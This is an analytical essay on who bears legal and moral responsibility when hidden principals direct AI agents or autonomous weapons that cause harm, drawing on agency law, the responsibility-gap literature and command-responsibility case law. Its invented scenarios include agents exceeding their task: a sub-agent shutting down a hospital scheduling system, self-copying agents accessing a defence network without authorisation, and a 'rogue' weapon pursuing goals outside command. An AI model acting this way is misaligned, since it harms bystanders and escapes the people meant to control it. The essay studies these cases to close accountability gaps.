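# Who answers when a remotely directed AI agent causes harm and its chain of command is hidden

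## What goes wrong when an AI agent does harm and its director is hidden

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by acting through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text, an agent can send an email, run code or change a database itself, and can go on for hours after the person who set the goal has stopped watching. That person may be in another country, working through a hired contractor under a false name. Someone the agent harms may see the damage but have no idea who was behind it.

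Law and ethics have long dealt with people who act through others, and three of their theories are the obvious ones to try here. Command responsibility, which war crimes tribunals have applied, makes superiors criminally liable if they knew or should have known of their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Respondeat superior, a rule of agency and tort law, makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit within the scope of their work. Distributed responsibility, a view in ethics, holds that the many contributors to an outcome share responsibility for it, even if none is at fault alone. All three theories developed in response to human wrongdoers, who usually had identifiable superiors or employers.

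### From principal to sub-agent

Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products as they stood at the end of 2025, set four conditions. A system had to make consequential decisions without continuous input from its user. It had to pursue high-level goals, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls on its own without step-by-step instructions. It also needed write access to a computer, so that it could change things, and it had to handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. A person who gives such a system a vague, high-level instruction leaves it to choose how to carry the instruction out, and the harm often comes from the means it chooses.

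The word "agent" has a different meaning in law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, defines agency as a relationship between persons in which one agrees to act on another's behalf and subject to the other's control. Software cannot agree in that sense, so calling it an AI agent does not make it a legal agent. The legal term for the other party, "principal", is easier to apply to AI. A principal is the person, company or State on whose behalf and instructions an agent acts.

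Two more parties, the operator and the vendor, come between the principal and the harm. The operator sets up and runs the agent and holds the account it uses. A fraudster who runs his own agent is both operator and principal, while a contractor working for a client is only the operator. The vendor is the company hosting the AI model the agent calls, whether or not it developed that model. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products they studied relied on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so most of these agents have a vendor in the chain.

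For example, the principal might tell the operator in ordinary language, perhaps through a broker, what they want. The operator turns the request into a goal and gives the agent permission to use certain accounts and tools and spend up to a set budget. The agent's software sends the vendor's model the goal and whatever the agent has read so far. The model returns a next step, the software carries it out and adds the result to its next call to the model, and the loop repeats. If the task is large, a coordinating agent splits it among sub-agents.

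Some of those sub-agents may belong to other companies. Anita Srinivasan, a law student writing in June 2026, points out that the coordinating agent can select them during the task, so that no human chose the combination, and that the handoffs between them typically go unlogged. An AI agent can also delegate to a person, which *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, counts among the basic forms of delegation.

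An instruction can change at every handoff. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes how context may shrink and a sub-agent may misread its permissions. Tomašev and colleagues use "zone of indifference", a term from the study of organisations, for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. This zone is wide for current agents, which comply unless a request triggers a safety rule. A small misunderstanding at the top of a long chain can therefore pass down it unchallenged.

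People also act through chains of agents. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent who is authorized to appoint a subagent and does so is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct, and the subagent is also the principal's agent. These rules work because everyone in the chain is an identifiable person.

A hidden principal is one whose identity the victim and investigators do not know. Contract law deals with milder versions of this problem. Open Casebook's *Undisclosed Principal* (2025), a teaching text, distinguishes the "unidentified" principal, where the other side knows it is dealing with somebody's agent but not whose, from the "undisclosed" one, where it does not know an agent is involved. In both cases, the usual remedy is to bind the agent personally, so that the other side has someone to sue. The victim of an AI agent cannot sue the agent, because software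 has no assets and no court can summon it. The victim may not even realise that software was involved. For 21 of the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI. Six products explicitly presented themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would.

### A hospital and a market

Two invented cases put these roles to work.

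In the hospital case, an anonymous client (the hidden principal) pays a contractor (the operator) to obtain the records of a company that supplies hospitals. The contractor runs an AI agent on a hosted model and instructs it to collect the records. The agent divides the job among sub-agents, one of which shuts down a scheduling system, and patients are harmed. There is no evidence that anyone asked for the shutdown.

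The market case takes place in an armed conflict. A militia officer receives coordinates from a foreign State's liaison, whom nobody can name, and launches autonomous drones at them. Once activated, the drones select and attack targets without further human intervention. They hit a market and kill civilians. Witnesses can name the officer, but they cannot say whether the liaison sent the coordinates of the market or of something near it, or how the drones' software affected the choice of target.

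### Who, what and how

In these cases, it is unclear who gave the instruction, what it said, and how it led to the harmful act. In the hospital case, investigators do not know who the client is, whether the client wanted the records only by lawful means or by any means, or why a sub-agent that was supposed to copy files switched off a scheduling system.

Linking an agent's observed actions to the account, operator or principal behind it is called tracing. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evidence is split between the victim and the vendor. The victim sees the damage, the network traffic and the accounts from which the actions came. The vendor has the text that went into and out of the model, with a time and an account attached, but cannot see what the agent did in the outside world. Neither can link the two halves alone. In the 2026 intrusion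 into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the link to OpenAI emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations connected. The paper adds that human attackers pose the same difficulty, but argues that agents change the speed and the number of systems involved, and can cause harm without any operator intending it.

Uncovering one hidden fact can leave others hidden. In the hospital case, a vendor's log might record what the contractor told the agent and much of what the agent did next. But the account belongs to the contractor, so the client would stay hidden.

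*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which everyone knows who gave the instruction but the route from it to the crime is lost. A householder in 2030 taps "Yes" when an app offers to speed up the home internet connection. The app's agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without authorisation, a felony under the US computer crime statute. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and no one claims the one that approved the unauthorised connection.

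A long chain of command also makes it harder for the principal to see what the agents are doing. Tomašev and colleagues warn of an "accountability vacuum" in long chains, since nobody can reasonably expect a user to audit a sub-agent many steps removed. They also note that a malicious principal can exploit a long chain by splitting an illegal aim into parts that each look harmless. Any one instruction then reveals little about the aim, even to the people and agents who carry it out.

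A legal theory may therefore handle one kind of obscurity and fail on another. A rule that makes employers liable for what their employees do in the course of their work can apply even if nobody knows the exact instruction or the step at which things went wrong, but somebody must first identify the employer. Command responsibility does not require proof of an order, because the charge is a failure to prevent or punish. Prosecutors must still show what the superior knew or should have known, which is hard when the chain of command is unclear. Sharing responsibility among all the contributors lets a claim start with those already known, such as the contractor and the vendor, but working out how much each contributed requires reconstructing the route the instructions took.

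### What it takes to answer for a harm, and what the victim gets

An accountability gap exists when serious harm is done and no one can properly be punished, made to pay or made to answer for it. A case can have a gap in one of these respects and not in another.

Criminal guilt is the hardest to establish. A court needs a particular defendant, an act or omission that the law forbids, usually a guilty state of mind, and proof to a high standard. It cannot convict whoever sent the coordinates without identifying that person. A conviction gives the victim a public verdict and the offender's punishment. Compensation is secondary, and not every criminal court can award it.

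Civil liability exists mainly to compensate people who have been harmed. The standard of proof is lower than in criminal cases, carelessness is often enough, and sometimes the person who pays need not have done anything wrong. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an employer is liable for the torts (civil wrongs) of employees acting within the scope of their employment. A worker is an employee if the principal may dictate how the work is done as well as what it should achieve. A blameless company may therefore have to pay for an injured patient's treatment, but the patient may get very little explanation of what happened.

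Explanation belongs more to moral blame, which doesn't require a court and doesn't compensate anyone for their losses. According to Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, calling someone responsible means that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that others may rightly resent, censure or praise her. This is just only if she knew the relevant facts and was free to choose among alternatives. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, similarly writes that the bereaved are entitled to know who is responsible for a death and what that person's reasons were.

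States answer under separate rules, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). A State commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it, meaning conduct that legally counts as its own, breaches one of its international obligations. Among other cases, the conduct of private persons is attributable to a State when they act "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" that State. The general definition does not require intent or negligence, although a particular obligation may. A State that commits a wrongful act owes full reparation, which can mean restoring what was lost, paying compensation, or giving satisfaction such as a formal apology.

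These rules impose no prison sentences, and the claims they regulate belong to States. The families of those killed in the market would generally depend on a government willing to take up their case, though the Commission does not rule out rights that individuals may hold directly. The rules could still help the families, because the foreign State would owe reparation even if nobody ever learned the liaison's name, as long as investigators could show that the militia attacked on that State's instructions and that the attack broke the State's obligations.

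Victims also need a way to use each of these routes, and current systems seldom provide one. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) identifies 30 artifacts in which an agent's effects on third parties were plainly visible, but the people affected rarely had notice, standing, or a means of challenging what the agent had done.

### The responsibility gap argument

The problems so far have been finding people and proving things about them. Matthias had a deeper worry, that for some machines there may be no responsible person to find.

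1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had sufficient control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. With ordinary machines, somebody has that control. An operator who uses a machine as its maker specified takes on control and responsibility together. If the machine departs from the specification, the maker is responsible.
3. A machine that keeps learning in use changes the rules by which it acts, so neither maker nor operator can predict or control what it will do on a given occasion.
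4. For a growing class of machine actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be justly responsible.

Matthias adds that society will not give up such machines, so it has to change its moral practice and its law. One of his examples is an elevator that learns traffic patterns and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost. The maker could perhaps prove that waiting times will shrink in the long run, but could not have predicted this particular wait. Matthias rejects the reply that the maker knew the failure rate, because a statistic is no guarantee against a particular error. He allows that the maker might be responsible for selling the elevator without adequate warnings. That concession matters because someone who releases an agent with a vague task may foresee the kind of thing that could go wrong without foreseeing the particular event.

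The third premise does not fit the hospital case as it stands. Hosted models mostly do not retrain themselves during a task, so the unpredictability has to come from the loose goal, the material the agent reads, or the sub-agents it picks up. Matthias also observes that software agents act beyond their creator's view, and that the creator may learn of a fault only when it is too late to intervene, which fits the case better. The first premise is also weaker than it looks. Matthias deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, yet the employer's liability described above does not depend on the employer having controlled the particular act.

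Sparrow reaches a similar conclusion from the ethics of war. He starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, especially civilian deaths. He then imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered, even though it has not malfunctioned and its orders were clear, and asks who could be put on trial. He argues that the programmers cannot fairly be blamed if they disclosed the risk, or if the weapon has learned enough to make choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer's orders influenced the machine's choice but did not determine it, so punishing the officer would also be unfair. Nor can anyone punish the machine, because only something that can suffer can be punished. Sparrow concludes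 that deploying such weapons is wrong because it is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who is blamed.

Sparrow compares highly autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but too immature to answer for what they do. Weapons in service in 2007 seemed to him more like long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order to fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. He says his argument applies "at some point" as autonomy increases, but does not specify where. The militia officer's position in the market case depends heavily on whether his drones are more like artillery shells or child soldiers.

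Critics dispute nearly all of these premises. But even if they all hold, the argument concerns people whose names are known. Sparrow's tribunal can summon the programmer and the officer but has no just charge to bring against them. The client in the hospital case may be fully guilty but hidden, and then finding the client would close the gap without any new theory. But if the client wanted only a lawful copy of some records, and the shutdown was as unforeseeable as the wait on the 34th floor, identifying the client would do little to close the gap.

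## What tribunals require before a superior answers for a subordinate's crimes

Command responsibility does not require proof of an order, so it looks promising for cases where the chain of command is hidden and the order is often the hardest thing to prove. The tribunals developed the doctrine for human subordinates, and whether a machine could count as a subordinate is a separate question.

### From Yamashita to the Rome Statute

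The modern doctrine begins with the case of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japan's 14th Army Group in the Philippines while his troops committed atrocities there in 1944 and 1945. A US military commission convicted him, and the US Supreme Court let the conviction stand in 1946. The commission held that a commander could be criminally liable if murder and rape were widespread and he made no effective attempt to discover and control them. It thought it absurd, however, to call a commander a murderer because one of his soldiers had killed someone.

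This left it unclear whether Yamashita was guilty because he must have known or because he had failed to find out. The UN War Crimes Commission, which reviewed the post-war trials, thought that crimes on such a scale could be evidence of either, and concluded that the law needed clarifying. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY, 2001) reexamined the same trials in its Čelebići appeal judgment. It noted that the courts that had spoken of a commander's duty to know had also found that the accused had received warnings. The post-war cases therefore did not show that a commander was guilty of his troops' crimes merely because he had failed to keep himself informed.

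In 1977, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions put the doctrine into a treaty. Under Article 86(2), superiors are liable if they knew of a subordinate's breach, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude that it was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it. Article 87(3) requires a commander who is aware of such breaches by subordinates or "other persons under his control" to act to prevent them and, where appropriate, to start disciplinary or criminal proceedings.

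The statutes of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, which the UN Security Council set up in the 1990s, made a superior liable if he "knew or had reason to know" of a subordinate's crimes and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them or punish the perpetrators. In the appeal of the Bosnian commander Naser Orić, the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY, 2008) explained that prosecutors had to prove that a subordinate was criminally responsible, that the accused was his superior, that the accused knew or had reason to know of the crime, and that he failed to act.

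Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), keeps this structure with three changes. For military commanders, "should have known" replaces "had reason to know". Civilian superiors get a separate, stricter test of knowledge. The crimes must also have happened "as a result of" the superior's failure to exercise control properly, a phrase that ICC judges have interpreted in different ways.

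### Control without rank

Zdravko Mucić ran the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia in 1992, but prosecutors had no document appointing him, and he argued that he had no formal authority. The judges upheld his conviction because he had acted as the camp's commander in practice. He controlled the guards, sorted detainees for release or further detention, and arranged transfers. His own lawyers said that discipline was far better when he was there. He also argued that his kindness to detainees came from compassion, but the judges still treated it as evidence of his power.

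The test is effective control, which means the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. Rank is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The Čelebići judges allowed courts to presume that a person with formal powers has effective control unless proven otherwise. The ICTY (2008) returned to that presumption in the Hadžihasanović appeal and concluded that rank is a reasonable basis for assuming control, but that the prosecution must still prove control beyond reasonable doubt. This conclusion appears in *Superior responsibility*, an entry in the case-law database of the IRMCT, which took over the tribunals' remaining work.

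Even substantial influence over subordinates is not enough. According to IRMCT's *Effective control v. substantial influence*, the Čelebići judges found too little support in State practice and court decisions for a standard based on substantial influence. The Case Matrix Network, which collects international criminal case law, quotes the trial judges in the case of Dario Kordić, a Bosnian Croat politician, as finding that he had tremendous influence in central Bosnia, played an important role in military matters and sometimes issued orders. But he was a civilian outside the formal command structure, and the judges held that he lacked the material ability to prevent or punish crimes.

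In the Orić appeal, the ICTY held that a superior can have effective control through any number of intermediaries. The number matters only as evidence of whether he could actually have stopped or punished the perpetrators. Control does not have to be exclusive, so two superiors can both be liable for the same troops. But fighting alongside a unit in a joint operation does not by itself give a commander control over it.

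The fullest list of what judges look for comes from the ICC (2016), in its trial judgment on the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba. It gives ten indicators:

- the superior's official position and the tasks he actually carried out
- his power to issue orders, including orders to fight
- his ability to make people comply, including whether they did in fact obey
- his power to move units under a different command or change the command structure
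- his power to promote, replace, remove or discipline people and to start investigations
- his authority to send forces into combat and withdraw them
- his independent access to, and control over, weapons, communications equipment and other means of waging war
- his control over finances
- his capacity to represent the group in negotiations or to outsiders
- his public profile as a representative of the movement's ideology

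Signs that a superior lacked effective control include disobedience, a weak or broken chain of command, and another authority with exclusive control. The ICC treated all of these as matters of evidence, and IRMCT's *Indicators of effective control* likewise records a ruling that no definitive list exists and that judges must consider anything that might have impeded the superior. Someone directing a militia might well control its money and weapons without having a title or public profile, but prosecutors would still have to show that this gave him the ability to prevent or punish crimes. If the militia ignores his threats to cut off funds, he may have only influence over it, not effective control.

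### What the superior has to know

Prosecutors can prove actual knowledge through circumstantial evidence, such as the scale of the crimes, the available means of communication, or press reports to which the superior reacted. Under the ICC trial judgment, the only reasonable conclusion from that evidence must be that the accused himself knew, not just the public or other people in his organisation. He need not have known who the individual perpetrators were or every detail of what they did.

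The Yugoslavia tribunal's alternative, "had reason to know", covers a superior who had information that should have made him look further. In Čelebići, the prosecution wanted the standard to cover superiors who lacked such information because they had seriously neglected their duty to get it. The tribunal refused. A commander who fails to set up a monitoring system may deserve military discipline, but that failure alone does not make him guilty of his troops' crimes.

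The information can be quite general, which makes this standard less lenient than it may sound. The judges gave the example of a commander who hears that some of his soldiers are violent or unstable, or have been drinking before a mission. A report can count even if he never read it, as long as it was available to him. Courts may also presume that he knew if he had the means of finding out but deliberately did not use them.

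It is still uncertain whether "should have known" in the Rome Statute requires more of a commander than "had reason to know". Read literally, it could cover a commander who received no warning because he was careless about finding out. But the Čelebići judges held that "had reason to know" meant a duty to inquire further after a general warning, and they thought that on this reading the two standards might not differ much. In Bemba's case at the ICC, the trial judges found that he actually knew of the crimes, so they did not interpret "should have known". The appeal judges asked both sides whether the standards differed, but acquitted him on another ground without answering.

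The law professor Amann, in *In Bemba, Command Responsibility Doctrine Ordered to Stand Down*, quotes the scholar Roger Clark's warning that requiring actual knowledge would invite commanders "to see and hear no evil". A superior who is far away and communicates through others has ample opportunity to avoid learning of subordinates' crimes.

Civilian superiors have more protection than military commanders. The ICTY accepted that they can be liable if their control is similar to a military commander's, but left open whether all the other elements are the same. Article 28(b) of the Rome Statute requires that a civilian superior either knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, so carelessness is not enough. A business executive or government official who hires fighters through a broker might therefore be acquitted on facts that would be enough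 to convict an army officer, unless the court decides he was effectively acting as a military commander.

### What the superior has to do

Under ICC law, a commander has a duty to prevent crimes, to repress them, and to submit them to the competent authorities for investigation and prosecution. According to the ICC trial judges, breaching any one of these duties can make him liable, so punishing soldiers afterwards does not excuse a failure to stop them beforehand. Prevention can include training troops, getting reports on their operations, issuing orders against specific crimes, and removing violent subordinates. After a crime, the commander must at least establish the facts. If he cannot punish the perpetrators himself, he must refer the case to someone who can. Referring it to an authority that does not function may not be enough.

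A superior need only take necessary and reasonable measures, which judges have assessed by what he was actually able to do. If he took them, he is not liable even though the crimes happened anyway. Difficult conditions may therefore limit what he has to do, but they do not remove the duty. The Rwanda tribunal held in the 2011 appeal of the Rwandan officer Théoneste Bagosora, quoted in a Case Matrix Network compilation, that a crisis did not relieve a superior of his duty.

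### Subordinates whom nobody can name

Prosecutors need only identify the group or unit that committed the crimes at a particular place, as long as this allows the court to judge whether the accused was its superior. The ICC trial judges held this in Bemba's case, citing decisions of both UN tribunals. His lawyers had argued that prosecutors had to identify the perpetrators by name, although witnesses to an atrocity often recognise a uniform or a unit but not the individuals.

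Orić's case shows the limit of this flexibility. He commanded Bosnian government forces in Srebrenica, where detainees were murdered and cruelly treated in two buildings in the winter of 1992–93. Some of the perpetrators were guards, others came in from outside, and several remained unknown. The trial judges did not find that any of them were Orić's subordinates. They convicted him on the grounds that the military police ran the detention, their commander Atif Krdžić was responsible for what the guards did, and Orić controlled the military police through his chiefs of staff.

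On appeal, the prosecution argued that Orić could also be liable for other, unidentified military policemen who had helped the perpetrators. The ICTY answered that a court must establish that the culpable subordinates existed, even if it identifies them only loosely. The trial judges had not found that any military policeman except Krdžić took part, and they had not clearly explained what crime Krdžić himself had committed. His absence while the abuse continued did not amount to committing it, and it could not be tacit encouragement either, since that normally requires an authority figure to be present.

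The appeal judges acquitted Orić in July 2008. IWPR, which covered the trials, reports in *Oric Acquitted in Appeals Hearing* that the judges faulted the trial chamber for convicting him without establishing who committed the crimes, whether those people were his subordinates, and whether he knew. A subordinate can thus be anonymous, but the court needs enough evidence to find that at least one person under the superior's control was guilty of a crime.

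### Bemba and the remote commander

Bemba led the Movement for the Liberation of the Congo (MLC), a political party with an armed wing. In October 2002 he sent troops from his base in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to the neighbouring Central African Republic, whose president wanted help against a rebellion. Over the next few months, some of them murdered, raped and pillaged. The ICC tried Bemba from 2010 to 2014. International Justice Monitor (2018) records that the court convicted him on all five charges in March 2016, sentenced him to 18 years in prison that June, and acquitted him on appeal two years later.

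The trial judges had found that he controlled his troops from across the border. He had ultimate authority over decisions and discipline, controlled the MLC's funds, and gave the order to withdraw. He had also responded to reports of crimes with measures that included an inquiry, a speech to the troops, a letter to the UN's representative in the country, a fact-finding mission to the town of Sibut, and a court-martial. The trial judges considered these measures inadequate and thought his main motive was to protect the MLC's image. They listed further steps he could have taken, such as moving his troops away from civilians.

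The appeal judges split three to two in the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018). The majority ended the proceedings on some of the crimes because they fell outside the charges. It acquitted Bemba of the rest because it thought it was unreasonable to find that he had not taken all necessary and reasonable measures.

According to the majority, a commander does not have to take every conceivable measure. He may weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each, including its effect on military operations, and choose the least disruptive one he can reasonably expect to work. Judges must avoid hindsight and say specifically what he should have done. It isn't enough to list the crimes and the measures he might have taken.

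The majority then identified seven serious errors. The trial judges had:

1. failed to appreciate the difficulties that Bemba faced in investigating and prosecuting crimes as a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign country
2. ignored his uncontested claim that he had written to the Central African prime minister asking for an international inquiry
3. treated his wish to protect the MLC's reputation as a sign that his measures were not genuine
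4. blamed him for the shortcomings of inquiries without asking whether he knew of them and could have corrected them
5. found, without citing evidence, that he had not empowered other officials to investigate
6. failed to estimate how many crimes took place, although measures too weak to stop five hundred crimes might be adequate against twenty
7. relied on his failure to redeploy troops, when the prosecution had not told him that this was part of the case against him

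The first error has caused the most concern. The majority pointed to evidence that MLC investigators depended on local authorities for access, movement and contact with civilians. It conceded these limits did not completely prevent Bemba from investigating but held that the trial judges should have taken them into account. It also thought that, as a remote commander, he was not part of the investigations and so was not responsible for their results.

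Judges Monageng and Hofmański dissented, accusing the majority of reassessing the facts selectively, without reviewing all the evidence the trial judges had heard. The law professor Leila Sadat summarises their opinion in a critique reproduced in *Leila Sadat on the Bemba Gombo reversal* (Global Military Justice Reform, 2018). She agrees that an appeal court that reassesses the facts should consider all the evidence. She also argues that sending forces abroad might call for closer supervision, because of the risks and because modern commanders can reach their troops almost immediately by phone.

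Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* accepts that distance can affect what a commander knows, controls and can reasonably do. It criticises the majority for neither setting out Bemba's limitations fully nor explaining why they mattered so much. Effective control means being able to prevent or repress the crimes or refer them for prosecution. The majority left in place the trial judges' finding that Bemba had such control, so it needed to explain why he could not reasonably have done more.

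In a separate opinion that Amnesty International quotes, Judge Eboe-Osuji, a member of the majority, rejected the idea that geographic remoteness "would necessarily insulate" a commander from responsibility. He treated it as one circumstance among others, relevant mainly to deciding which measures were reasonable. Miles Jackson, an Oxford law professor writing in the same online debate as Amann, also thinks the judgment created no new legal rule about distance. Amann, however, thinks the majority went far towards excusing a commander for staying away from the field, and that a cost-benefit test is a poor fit for a duty to protect civilians.

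Jackson's reading of the law seems right, since even the majority tied distance to particular practical obstacles. The judgment may still make remote superiors harder to convict. A superior who sets up an inquiry and leaves it alone can now deny responsibility for its failures unless prosecutors show that he knew of serious flaws and could have fixed them, which is hard to prove when his communications are hidden. But Bemba's defence depended on the many steps he had taken, so the judgment is much less helpful to a remote superior who did nothing.

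Another Amnesty International article, *Making Sense of Command Responsibility*, also criticises the trial judges. It says they relied on vague, hypothetical measures and did not clearly decide whether Bemba had failed to prevent the crimes, although prosecutors had alleged poor training and unclear orders. Amnesty adds that the appeal majority gave considerable weight to MLC commissions and courts-martial, most of which had no mandate to charge murder or sexual violence.

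### Did the failure have to cause the crimes?

The words "as a result of" in Article 28 raise a logical problem because a failure to prevent a crime can contribute to it, but a failure to punish comes afterwards and cannot have caused it. Amnesty International therefore told the court in 2009 that causation was not a separate requirement. The pre-trial judges took a middle position, applying causation only to the duty to prevent and requiring only that the commander's failure had increased the risk of the crimes.

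The trial judges agreed that prosecutors did not have to prove that proper control by Bemba would have prevented the crimes. They thought there must be some personal connection between a commander and the crime but did not define it further. One of them, Judge Steiner (2016), interpreted the law in *Separate Opinion of Steiner* as requiring a link between the commander's failure and his subordinates' crimes.

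The appeal judges divided again, along different lines. Sadat reports that the two dissenters thought Article 28 required causation, while Judges Van den Wyngaert and Morrison, who voted to acquit, did not. Eboe-Osuji published his opinion later, and in the passages that Global Military Justice Reform quotes, he agrees with the dissenters on this point. He answers the problem of logic by arguing that failing to punish one crime can encourage the next. A commander who lets soldiers get away with a first rape may be responsible for later ones if prosecutors can prove the connection beyond reasonable doubt, but his failure to punish the first rape does not by itself make him responsible for it.

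Three of the five judges therefore favoured some causal requirement, but they disagreed about the outcome and never ruled on the point together. No later ICC judgment appears to have settled it, or the questions about "should have known" and remote command. The court more recently convicted the Darfur militia leader Ali Kushayb, but according to the Lieber Institute's *Guilty Unless Proven Innocent* (2026), it found that he had directed attacks and taken part in the crimes himself. The case therefore offers little guidance on superiors who merely failed to act.

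### A hidden superior and a hidden subordinate

The tribunals apply this doctrine only to international crimes, so it could cover the hospital case only if the shutdown was part of a war crime or another such crime. The market case is a better test because it took place in an armed conflict.

There, the foreign State's liaison is the hidden figure. Prosecutors would need to identify him, because the evidence of control and knowledge has to concern a particular person, but they would not have to prove that he held any formal position over the militia.

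Even if investigators find the liaison, he might not be liable as a superior, because someone who sends coordinates may have great influence over a militia without being able to discipline its members or call off an attack. He might instead be liable for helping with the crime or committing it through others, as Momčilo Perišić, Charles Taylor and Rodrigo Duterte were variously accused of doing. In the meantime, prosecutors could charge any known superior in the militia who had effective control over those responsible, because control does not have to be exclusive.

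A hidden subordinate causes less difficulty. Suppose witnesses can say the drones came from the officer's unit but not which of its members launched them. He could still be liable for what his unit did if he knew or should have known and failed to act. But if several militias were using the same drones and nobody could say whose members attacked the market, the case against him would fail for lack of a proven link between him and the attackers.

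Prosecutors must also prove that the unnamed person committed a crime. If he launched the drones at what he honestly believed was a military target, and the software selected the market instead, he may not have committed one. In that case, under the rule in Orić's case, the officer could not be held responsible as his superior.

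## Whether an AI agent can count as a subordinate

If the person who launched the drones committed no crime, his superior escapes command responsibility, even if the superior knew the software was unreliable. Some lawyers would close this gap by treating the machine as the subordinate. An officer would then answer for failing to control his drones, much as he answers for failing to control his soldiers.

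*Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) makes the most developed argument that an AI agent can count as a subordinate. It deals with weapons that find and attack targets inside computer networks, which are closer to today's AI agents than drones are. Its main example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility, although not during an armed conflict. The worm found its target industrial controllers, made the centrifuges spin too fast and fed false readings to the staff. The facility's network had no connection to the internet, so the worm's operators could not reach it once it was inside.

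### Command by technical means

Buchan and Tsagourias accept that courts built the doctrine around relationships between people, but argue that a commander's relationship with an autonomous weapon "resembles and replicates" his relationship with soldiers. Soldiers make their own decisions in battle but remain subordinates because they act within an organised system of planning, orders, supervision and correction. On this view, an autonomous weapon acts within the same system, and software is only a different means of control from personal authority.

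Most of the indicators of effective control from Bemba's trial then seem to apply to the weapon. A commander can give it orders, change its task, monitor it, replace it or withdraw it. He has effective control if he can watch it in real time and abort an attack. His control becomes doubtful if the weapon acts too fast for anyone to supervise, sends back more data than anyone can read, or enters a closed network as Stuxnet did.

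An unexpected act does not by itself end the commander's control. Buchan and Tsagourias do not regard a weapon that misinterprets its instructions as disobedient, because it is still carrying them out. They make an exception for a "rogue" weapon that pursues a goal outside the framework of command. A court would find this distinction awkward to apply, because it would have to decide whether the weapon was doing its task badly or doing something else. The commander would escape liability in the second case, even though that case may well be more alarming.

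They are stricter about knowledge, and do not accept a commander's plea that he did not understand the technology. He should have known of the danger if the weapon had mistaken a civilian network for a military one in training, if a security company had published a defect, or if he had neglected to install an available update that would have helped the weapon tell the two apart. But if the weapon is so adaptive that no reasonable commander could foresee what it would do, he may not be liable.

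Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, extend the idea to software systems that only recommend targets, calling them "digital subordinates". One of their examples is Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza to score people by how closely they resembled Hamas operatives, with a reported error rate of up to ten percent. They would also treat developers, procurement officers and operators as de facto commanders, because the people who choose the training data and set the thresholds shape which targets the software proposes.

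This stretches the doctrine a long way. The tribunals have held that even substantial influence is not effective control, and a developer who chose the training data years ago usually cannot call off a strike. Buchan and Tsagourias are more cautious and would count an outside programmer as a second commander only in exceptional cases, and manufacturers and developers not at all. The theory is also less necessary for Lavender than for an autonomous weapon, because a person approves Lavender's targets. If that person commits a crime, their superior can be held responsible under existing law.

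### Reaching the commander by other routes

Other proposals would hold the commander responsible without claiming that present law already covers machines. In *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, Spadaro (2023) reports that the legal scholar Margulies would adapt the doctrine to accommodate some forms of machine criminality. States could do this by amending the Rome Statute, agreeing a new treaty, or changing their military manuals and penal codes until customary law followed. Spadaro doubts that this would be useful. If no human subordinate had committed a crime, the commander would be liable merely for negligence in a position of supposed control, which she thinks conflicts with the principle of no punishment without fault.

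Spadaro also mentions the wider idea of "command accountability", which covers administrative and other non-judicial measures as well as criminal charges. Its defenders argue that there is no gap because armed forces hold commanders accountable for every weapon they use. For example, a commander could lose his post over a drone strike that no court would consider a crime. But this works only inside a military that disciplines its officers, and the contractor in the hospital case has no military superiors.

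One philosophical argument challenges a central premise of Sparrow's case, that a commander has too little control over an autonomous weapon to be fairly blamed for what it does. On this argument, her control depends on what would happen if she gave different orders. Suppose she is free to deploy the weapon or hold it back, and only deploying it puts civilians at risk. Whether the weapon harms anyone then depends on her order, even if she cannot choose or predict whom it will harm. She can therefore be morally responsible simply because she is in command.

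This is a good reply to Sparrow, but it gives less support to the legal theory. It covers only control, not what the commander must know. It also works just as well if the weapon is a tool, so it gives no reason to call the weapon a subordinate.

### Persons and tools

Spadaro first objects that only a person can be a subordinate. Additional Protocol I refers to "persons" under a commander's control, and the Rome Statute to "forces", which she takes to mean organised armed forces, groups and units. Several of the Bemba indicators, such as the power to promote people or represent a movement's ideology, make sense only for humans. A commander can replace or withdraw an autonomous weapon, but he can do the same with any weapon, including a missile, so this power does not show that the weapon is his subordinate.

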